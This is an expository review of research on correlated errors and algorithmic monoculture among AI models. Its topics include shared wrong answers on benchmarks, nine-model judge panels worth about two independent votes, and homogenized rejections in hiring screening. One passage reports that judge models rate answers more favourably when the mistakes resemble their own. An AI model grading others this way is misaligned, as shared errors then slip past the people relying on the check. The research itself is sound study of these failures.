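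People sometimes use a model's good advice without adopting its errors. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave some of their 991 participants a forecasting assistant instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. When asked directly for forecasts, the assistant overestimated all six quantities in the study, by 13 to 471 percent. Yet its users' errors were 28 percent smaller than those of people with a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the trial did not establish why. The questions concerned figures such as share indices and exchange rates, so participants may have compared the assistant's numbers with current values from elsewhere. Such a comparison helps only if the other source doesn't have the same bias.

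A large error is easier to catch than a small bias. Suppose a loan officer corrects every draft offer that is more than $2,000 from the correct price. With normally distributed random errors of the size assumed earlier, that is about a third of the drafts. The model's bias makes large overcharges slightly more common than large undercharges, so the corrections also reduce the average overcharge, from $50 to about $10. An officer who catches only errors above $4,000 would reduce it only to about $37. But if the model had no random error and overcharged every borrower by exactly $50, neither officer would change any offer, and the average overcharge would stay at $50.

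## How far models from different companies make the same errors

A loan officer who doubts a draft offer could ask a second company's model for a price, and a country's banks could buy from five suppliers instead of one. Both precautions work only if the models make different errors. A second model that also misreads the freelance violinist's income will confirm the wrong price. If all five suppliers' models overcharge by about $50, borrowers lose as much as they would with one supplier.

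The net total depends on the mean of the models' average biases. That mean can be near zero, for example if half of all employers use a model that favours white names and half use one that favours Black names. It was far from zero for the three companies' models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which all leaned towards "yes". Most comparisons between companies use multiple-choice tests, which measure how often two models make the same mistake on the same question. The results are direct evidence about whether models get the same cases wrong and how useful a second opinion is, but weaker evidence about average bias.

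### The same wrong option

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues used answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong option.

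When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, models matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of the pairs on Helm matched more often than random picks would.

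In a third test, which was closer to real work, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. The researchers rated a quarter of the combinations by hand, and a model's error was the gap between its rating and theirs. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an odd rating by a researcher adds the same apparent error to every model.

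Coming from the same company made less difference than one might expect. On Helm, the errors of two models from the same company matched 2.2 percentage points more often than those of two models from different companies, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added about 5.5 points. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6.

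Models with different names can also be nearly identical. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both got about 22 percent of the Helm questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

### Allowing for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that uses all the questions and then subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

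similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and spread their mistakes evenly, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the questions. Both would be wrong on 9 percent and would pick the same wrong option in a third of those cases, which adds 3 points and brings expected agreement to 52 percent. If the models agree on 76 percent of the questions, their similarity score is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means that they agree less often.

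The full measure uses the probability each model gives to each option, not just its top choice. A model that gives two options 49 and 51 percent is very similar to one that gives them 51 and 49 percent, though their top choices differ.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Models in the more accurate bands were more similar to each other on both test sets.

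Models whose errors are more similar can still do less harm if they are also more accurate. Averaging leaves an error of σ²ρ, and for right-or-wrong answers the variance σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. If accuracy rises from 70 to 95 percent while the error correlation ρ doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, σ²ρ falls from 0.084 to 0.038. There would be fewer errors, but a second model would catch a smaller fraction of them.

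Both research groups also tested how models grade each other's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether free-text answers from 39 models were right, without showing them the correct answers. A large Qwen model accepted 71 percent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 percent right against the small Qwen model's 41 percent. The favouritism also extended to models from other companies. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

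Kim and colleagues explain that a judge model overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. If a bank used a second model to check the first one's loan offers, the errors both models make would be the most likely to get through.

### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated the effective number of a panel of nine models from seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

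The average error correlation between two models was 0.391, close to the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between different small models. The formula for the effective number gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the nine judges were equivalent to little more than two independent ones. With the same average correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent judges.

Kohli used a simulation to estimate how accurate the nine models' majority vote would have been if their errors were independent. Kohli first recorded how often each model confused each label with each other one, separately for sentence pairs on which people had disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. The simulation then drew nine independent votes from these frequencies, 10,000 times for each sentence pair. The simulated majority was right about 94 percent of the time, but the real majority was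 right only 72.0 percent of the time, almost the same as the best single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, at 71.8 percent. The models were right 67.5 percent of the time on average, so voting added 4.5 points, whereas it would have added more than 26 if their errors had been independent.

All nine models were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on less than one pair. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time.

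The panel did no better on three other tests. Two again used human labels, one for more sentence pairs and the other for a choice between two explanations of an event. In the third, the panel judged which of two AI-written replies was better.

| Test | Effective number of the nine models | Best single model | Majority vote | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
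| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choice of explanation | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choice of AI reply | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

New wording, reordered labels and a higher temperature hardly changed the effective number in the main test. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Statistical methods that weighted some votes more than others also helped little. The best stable method closed only about a tenth of the gap between real and predicted accuracy.

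Whether two models came from the same company was a poor guide to how independent they were. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16. By the formula, Gemini and Scout together count as 1.7 independent votes, compared with only 1.2 for Gemini and Claude.

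Kohli found that every model got the same 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs wrong. About half of the mistakes on those pairs were labeling a pair a contradiction when it wasn't one, although only 16.5 percent of the 1,000 pairs were contradictions. The sample is small, but this looks like a bias in one direction shared by models from several companies.

Kohli also estimated an effective number for people, which came to 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 on the three tests with human labels. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pool of a hundred, treating the people as interchangeable, rather than using actual panels. The models had nine votes rather than ten, but this makes little difference, since nine human votes would have given about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9.

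A more serious problem is that the same hundred people also determined the correct answers. If most of them made the same mistake, that mistake counted as the correct answer, and a model that avoided it was marked wrong. The human figures therefore cannot include any error that most of these people shared. They are reasonable evidence that people's answers vary more than models' answers do, but they do not show that people share fewer errors.

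### A test on Colombian law

Newer models had similar difficulties on the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026). Fifteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. This average can overstate agreement if it includes questions that only one model got wrong, since a single model always agrees with itself.

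A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions. The average model scored about 75 percent and the vote beat 11 of the 15, so someone who did not know in advance which model was best would have gained from voting. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. But the vote did worse than the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5 percent, because weaker models that shared a mistake often outvoted it.

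At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues infer that the models as a group know the answers but no vote can extract them. However, if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right on 98.7 percent of the questions, so the figure is less impressive than it seems.

As in the other studies, the similarity between models' answers was more closely related to ability than to company. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models can also fail the same question without sharing a misconception. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models did not have, others referred to recent court rulings, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Better-trained models could all fail such questions too.

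### Answers with no correct version

Most requests to chatbots have no single right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. On a scale where 1 means identical, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. When DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o described a range of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

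Jiang and colleagues gave a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers as a reference, but those pairs mostly answered different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they shared a topic, a language and a style. The lowest average similarities between different models are no higher than this. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* says that the random pairs only illustrate the scale and are not a matched baseline.

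Models from different companies still give some of the same answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80 percent of the answers included a river. Among answers from 43 of the models in the original study, 90 percent did. It is unknown whether people's answers would vary more, since the river is also among the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect answers from people online, but discarded it because they suspected most of the submissions came from language models.

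These results suggest that someone who asks three companies' chatbots for ideas may often get the same idea in different words. They do not measure bias, because a popular metaphor is not an error.

### Why separate companies' models might err alike

One proposed cause is that developers train their models on much of the same text, so a misconception common in that text can enter all of them. Another is that later training is also similar. Begin and colleagues found that preference training made copies of one model more alike, and Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues also looked at Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ.

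Imitation is a third possibility. Developers sometimes train a model on text that another model wrote, and such text also reaches the web, where later models learn from it. Imitation can pass on an average bias as well as mistakes on particular cases. A new lending model trained on a million of the old model's offers would learn to add the extra tenth of a point, even if another company built it with different hardware and a different architecture.

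No experiment has separated these causes for the leading companies' models, whose training data are mostly secret. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and synthetic text only as possible explanations. In Kim and colleagues' data, the recorded characteristics, including company and accuracy, accounted for between a third and three fifths of the variation in how often pairs of models agreed.

Another approach is to use how models write to predict which ones will fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests and compressed them in pairs. Compression programs save space by using recurring patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. Tieman and Markou subtracted the saving that length and the mix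 of characters would predict, to measure how differently two models arrange their text.

In all ten of the unrelated tests that Tieman and Markou tried, models that differed more on the compression measure gave the same wrong answer less often. The average correlation was a modest −0.22 after they allowed for ability and for differences in meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once they held the compression measure fixed. Groups of five models chosen to vary on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers in majority votes than equally able groups. So a buyer who wants an independent second opinion can learn something from how models behave that they could not learn from brand names.

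### Hard questions or shared faults

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a basic objection to much of this evidence. Claiming that models agree too much requires a standard for how much independent models would agree, and the usual standards treat every question as equally hard. Garg also co-wrote *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, one of the studies the paper criticises.

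Suppose half the questions in a yes-or-no test are easy and half are hard. Every model has a 95 percent chance of getting an easy question right and a 45 percent chance of getting a hard one right, and within each half the models' errors are independent. Over the whole test, each model is right 70 percent of the time, and the error correlation between any two models is 0.30, only because both fail more often on the hard half.

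Some wrong options are also more plausible than others. If three quarters of the wrong answers to each four-option question went to one option and the rest were split evenly between the other two, two models that chose independently would pick the same wrong option 59 percent of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues found almost exactly this rate on Helm.

Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question two numbers: d, which is higher for easier questions, and a, which measures how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones. The probability of a right answer is

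Φ(a × θ + d)

where Φ is the same normal probability as in the voting model. Jo and colleagues estimated all these numbers from the models' own answers. They then subtracted the predicted probability from each result and calculated how strongly the remainders of different models were correlated. To allow for tempting options, they treated every option as a separate item.

They used data from the same two leaderboards. When they treated all questions as equally difficult, the models' remaining errors were strongly correlated. When they gave each question its own difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. Much of the apparent excess agreement came from models failing the same hard questions.

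The same researchers also found a weakness in this correction. If ten almost identical models all fail the same hundred questions, and difficulty is estimated from their answers alone, those questions look extremely hard and all the others look easy, so no correlation remains to explain. If ten very different models then answer those questions easily, the original ten turn out to share a fault.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 57 simple programs that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many small decision trees and tend to make similar mistakes. The forests' errors looked unrelated when the researchers analysed only the forests, but the correlation appeared as they added other kinds of program. They found the same pattern on Helm when they analysed OpenAI's models first alone and then alongside other companies' models.

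A more flexible correction does not solve the problem. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however correlated, there is some set of hidden factors that makes the models independent once those factors are accounted for. Researchers therefore have to decide, on grounds other than fit, which factors should not count as monoculture. For Helm, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were independent or too uniform for the test to detect it. For Hugging Face, they concluded that some monoculture exists. The Hugging Face models fell into two clusters, which corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to strengths in particular subjects.

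These results seem to contradict Kohli, who found that difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, or 13.5 percent with ten levels of difficulty instead of three. Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among sentence pairs of similar difficulty. The average correlation between models' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty by this measure could account for only a small part of the correlation.

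Both findings can be right because they are based on different measures of difficulty. Kohli called a sentence pair hard if people disagreed about it, whereas Jo and colleagues called a question hard if models failed it. Suppose 95 of 100 people label a pair "neutral" and all nine models label it "contradiction". The pair is easy by Kohli's measure, so difficulty cannot explain why the models failed together, but it is extremely hard by Jo and colleagues' measure, so difficulty explains the failure completely.

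Kohli probably understates the role of difficulty, because three or ten levels of human disagreement are a coarse scale. Estimating difficulty from the models' answers overstates that role, because it treats a fault that all the models share as a property of the question. Many of the questions that every model got wrong also divided people. Of these 51 sentence pairs, 36 were in the third on which people disagreed most and only 5 in the third on which they agreed most. But the models also share some errors on questions that most people find easy. On the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people gave the same label, the nine models had an effective number of only 2.67.

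### Whether errors cancel and whether others would do better

Whether a shared error cancels does not depend on its cause. In the yes-or-no example, a majority vote of very many models would get the hard half of the questions wrong, whether those questions are hard for everyone or only for models trained on the same web pages. Kohli's panel would still have an effective number of 2.18 even if question difficulty explained the whole correlation. The raw correlation is therefore the right one to use for premises 2 and 3.

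Premise 6 compares the models with the judges they replace, so it matters a great deal why the models share an error. Suppose every company's model underestimates the violinist's income. If the application omits half of that income, a loan officer with the same file will make the same error, and replacing the model with people will not help. If the models instead learned from the same articles that musicians are poor, an officer who knows some musicians may set the right price for the loan.

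Difficulty scores based on the models' own answers cannot distinguish these cases, because the application would be scored as equally hard in both. Telling them apart requires giving the same applications to the other judges. Neither Jo and colleagues' correction nor Kim and colleagues' agreement rates therefore establish whether people would have made the same errors as the models.

The remedy also depends on why the models made the same error. Some models failed a Colombian question because they lacked the document it referred to. They need that document, and adding more models to the vote would not supply it. If models share a misconception, the document might not help, but a judge with a different background could.

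### Where companies' models differ

Models from different companies are less alike when they have to choose between values. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used AI to help write more than 300,000 requests that each brought two values into conflict. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and other models scored how strongly each answer favoured a given value, on a scale from 0 to 6. At least two of the twelve differed meaningfully on over 220,000 requests. On more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed.

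One request was about whether an internet provider should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy urban areas. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices for the poor, while GPT-4.1 stressed the importance of profit.

Some of the models' values differed by company. On the requests where the models' responses differed most, Anthropic's models put more weight on ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, and OpenAI's on efficiency. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok more often emphasised emotional depth. Other values, including business effectiveness and social equity, showed no clear pattern by company. Claude models also declined problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models. But every model declined more often when a request carried a risk of child grooming, so models from different companies can share a tendency when their developers want the same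 thing.

Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so ordinary requests would probably produce less of it. They took the list of values from conversations with Claude models and mostly used Claude models to score the answers, which may have exaggerated some differences and hidden others. Most of these conflicts between values have no correct answer, so whether a lean towards profit or equity is a bias depends on what someone thinks the balance should be.

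Using models from different companies can still reduce the net bias. If every internet provider took pricing advice from copies of one model, poor customers across the country would gain or lose together. If providers used several companies' models, some would get advice that favoured those customers and others would get advice that did not. These biases would partly offset each other in the average price, but a customer with only one local provider would still pay whatever that provider's model recommended.

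## When one applicant meets the same error at many employers

Suppose a thousand good applicants each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 10 percent of them. Together the employers make about 1,000 wrong rejections. If they decide independently, about 349 applicants get no wrong rejection, 387 get one and 264 get two or more. The chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers instead use one model that always gives an applicant the same result, 100 applicants get ten rejections each and the other 900 get none.

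The total number of errors and each employer's error rate are the same in both cases. The harm comes from employers sharing the same error about the same applicant. Applicants whom the model underrates meet that error at every employer that uses it, which can happen even when the model's average bias is zero.

When employers' errors are only partly related, the chance that they all reject a good applicant is between the chances for independent and identical errors. In the one-factor normal model of correlated votes, all ten employers reject about one good applicant in 600 if the correlation between their hidden scores is 0.5.

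### Measuring outcome homogenization

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced a measure of outcome homogenization:

homogenization = share of people whom every decision-maker fails / product of the decision-makers' failure rates

The denominator is the share of people who would fail everywhere if decisions were independent, so a value of 1 means that people fail everywhere as often as chance predicts. With the shared model in the example, the value is 0.1/0.1¹⁰, or one billion. With two employers instead of ten, it would be 10, so comparisons are fair only between groups with similar numbers of employers and similar failure rates.

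A "failure" can be a mistake or simply a rejection, and some rejections are just. Someone who has not passed the bar exam should expect every law firm to turn them down.

The same researchers tested whether shared training data makes models fail the same people. On credit and census records, models trained on the same people's data usually scored higher on this measure than models trained on separate random samples. Their error rates were almost the same, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In the image tests, models adapted from a shared foundation model scored lower on the measure than models trained from scratch.

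*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that recognise emotions in faces, spoken commands, and praise or criticism in text. The study used eleven sets of test data and compared three competing systems for each task, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On one set of spoken digits, the three systems failed on 22, 26 and 47 percent of recordings. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9 percent, almost five times as many. In all eleven sets, shared failures were more common than they would have been if the systems had failed independently.

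Improving one system did little to help the people whom all three systems failed. When a system improved from one year to the next, on average only 10 percent of its newly correct answers were on cases that both competitors got wrong, though such cases made up 27 percent of the errors it could have fixed. In one update, Amazon's system corrected 78 cases that all three had gotten wrong but created 78 new cases that all three got wrong.

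People also fail on the same cases. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' judgements were more alike than two models' judgements. Only the models showed a racial pattern. For the darkest skin, both models failed 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and for the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. This comparison covers only two models and two dermatologists, so it is weak evidence about either group in general.

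Some of the shared failures came from hard cases, since the two models' errors were close to independent on lesions that both dermatologists got right. But in the test of facial emotions, all three commercial systems failed on some pictures that most or all of the human labellers agreed on.

### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real screening decisions from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for other employers. The data covered 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

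Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model scored every applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read them all.

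Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, compared with 4 percent of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 percent of its applicants, the average rate, the figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. In their own calculation, which used each position's actual rejection rate, the researchers also found more people rejected everywhere than would be expected by chance, whatever the number of applications.

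Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4 percent is about 21 people. The 522 may also be unrepresentative, because people stop applying once they get a job, which leaves more unsuccessful applicants among those with ten applications.

A simulation avoids this second problem. The models always give the same score to the same game results, so pymetrics could calculate what they would have recommended for applications that nobody made. Bommasani and colleagues drew a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 of them from 495 models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers limited each person to models that had also screened people with overlapping applications. An applicant then had to face 25 models before the chance of rejection by all of them fell below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models'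 decisions had been independent.

Exact copies of a model explain little of this shared error. Different employers shared 42 of the models, and anyone who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score twice, but few people did. More often, separately trained models seem to have given similar weight to the same game results. pymetrics kept those results for 330 days and reused them for new applications, so someone who played badly because of a headache could be at a disadvantage for most of a year, even if every employer's model were different. Part of the shared error may come from the reused results rather than the models.

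### The comparison with 83,000 applications

Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters to see whether such patterns also arise without a common vendor. Kline, Rose and Walters had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms and recorded which firms called back. Bommasani and colleagues counted applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one applicant.

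| Applications per person | Rejected by all, one vendor | If independent (from the average rate) | Rejected by all, 108 firms | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | about 3% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4% | about 0.02% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

At ten applications, about the same share of people were rejected everywhere in both sets of data, but chance explains that share much better for the 108 firms than for pymetrics. The firms called back only about a quarter of applicants, so many people would be rejected everywhere by bad luck, and a statistical test found no departure from independence. Because pymetrics recommended more than half of applications, chance alone would rarely leave anyone with ten rejections.

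Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may be distinctive of centralised screening. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and weak ones would often fail everywhere even if each employer judged them separately. Suppose half of all applicants pass 80 percent of screens, the other half pass 36.4 percent, and every decision is independent. The average pass rate is the same 58.2 percent as at pymetrics, but 0.5 percent of people would fail all ten screens, more than thirty times as many as if everyone had the same chance of passing. Larger differences between applicants would raise that share.

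The researchers had no separate measure of who was qualified, so they could not tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. They also did not know whom the employers hired. The results come from one vendor with an unusual test, and they end in 2022, before employers could use today's language models to read résumés.

A California lawsuit concerns a much larger vendor, Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. An applicant alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs, according to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026). By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age discrimination claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday replied that its customers configure the tools and make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its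 AI scored the people who joined.

A long run of rejections does not by itself prove a shared cause. Even if every employer decided independently, someone with a 3 percent chance of success at each would get a hundred rejections in a row about 5 percent of the time. Scores would be stronger evidence if they showed that the same applicants did badly at many of Workday's customers and better at comparable employers that used other software.

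### Gaps that the overall figures hid

The pymetrics data also contained differences between racial groups. US regulators may investigate a hiring procedure for adverse impact, which means that it selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate of the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of those from white applicants and 52.5 percent of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

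Bommasani and colleagues then checked each position separately, as the US guidelines require for a single employer. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6 percent had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3 percent of positions and 15 percent of applications. If these positions had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

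The overall figure hid the large gaps mainly by averaging them with small ones elsewhere. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, but there was little of that here because only 0.5 percent of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants.

The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model and the games contained no names or other obvious signs of race. Three fifths of applicants did not state their race, so the counts of affected applications are probably too low. As with the repeated rejections, the data cannot show whether the gaps reflected real differences in suitability for the jobs. US regulators can, however, open an investigation without settling that question.

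### When the number of jobs is fixed

An applicant rejected by every employer might have been left without a job even if the employers had not shared a model. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. When every employer ranks the candidates in the same order, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on until the jobs are filled, so an applicant rejected by one employer can still be hired by another.

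By this reasoning, the example of the ten employers assumes too much by giving every employer a fixed pass mark. With independent decisions, almost all of the thousand good applicants then pass somewhere, but they could all find work only if the employers had a thousand jobs to fill.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole racial or other social group. If every available algorithm ranked all members of a group last, sharing one would certainly exclude that group, while using several might not. If no algorithm were that extreme, a shared one could not exclude everyone in a group, but several different rankings together still could.

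The point about numbers is correct, but it leaves open who goes without a job and for how long. If a shared model misjudges a good applicant, someone less suitable gets the job, and the good applicant may lose out again the following year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings will change. That helps the misjudged applicant only if the error comes from something that changes. The point about numbers also depends on a fixed number of places. A lender has no fixed number of loans to make, so if every lender's model misreads the violinist's income, the violinist gets no loan, and the loan doesn't necessarily go to someone else.

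*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports hiring simulations in which 20 language models ranked real résumés. In one, each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. Even when 20 employers used different models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if employers had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the difference is error.

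In the second, 30 employers with one post each competed for 60 applicants, so 30 people got jobs whichever models the employers used. Those hired did better when all employers used one model, because the same favoured applicants got many offers and could choose the employer they liked most. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find work when employers ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. A shared model therefore reduces the advantage of people with more time to apply, but someone it has misjudged also gains little by trying elsewhere.

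### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Employers can also lose by sharing an algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that two firms can each have good reason to adopt the same, more accurate algorithm and still end up with worse hires than before.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm first chooses whether to use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's. The recruiters make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

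Suppose three candidates are worth $20,000, $10,000 and nothing to either firm. We describe the errors with the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. We assume that each such pair halves the probability of a recruiter's ranking, so the recruiter puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time. We assume that the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. The table gives the average value of one firm's hire.

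| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | $12,415 | $12,280 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | $12,789 | $12,372 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then gets $12,372, which is $43 less than if both had kept their recruiters. When both use the algorithm and it wrongly ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. If each firm used its own recruiter, the second firm might correct the first one's mistake.

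The general proof follows the same logic. At some level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm gains exactly as much from the algorithm as from its own recruiter. Two firms that share the algorithm then each do only as well as a firm that uses a recruiter while its rival uses the algorithm. But that firm would do better if its rival also used a recruiter, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Two recruiters therefore produce better hires than the shared algorithm. If the algorithm then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but the hires are still worse than those two recruiters would make.

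The proof needs two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings put different candidates at the top, the top candidate in either ranking is on average better than the runner-up in that ranking. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when the firm before it was less accurate. Some kinds of random error break the first condition. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case where independent rankings bring no benefit, and another, with 15 candidates, where a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival.

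The loss in the three-candidate example is about a third of a percent, and it occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first about 59.3 to 60.5 percent of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would keep its recruiter. Above it, the algorithm is accurate enough that both firms gain from sharing it. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In another case the loss is about 4 percent, but the candidates' values are centred on zero, so the loss is a percentage of a small total.

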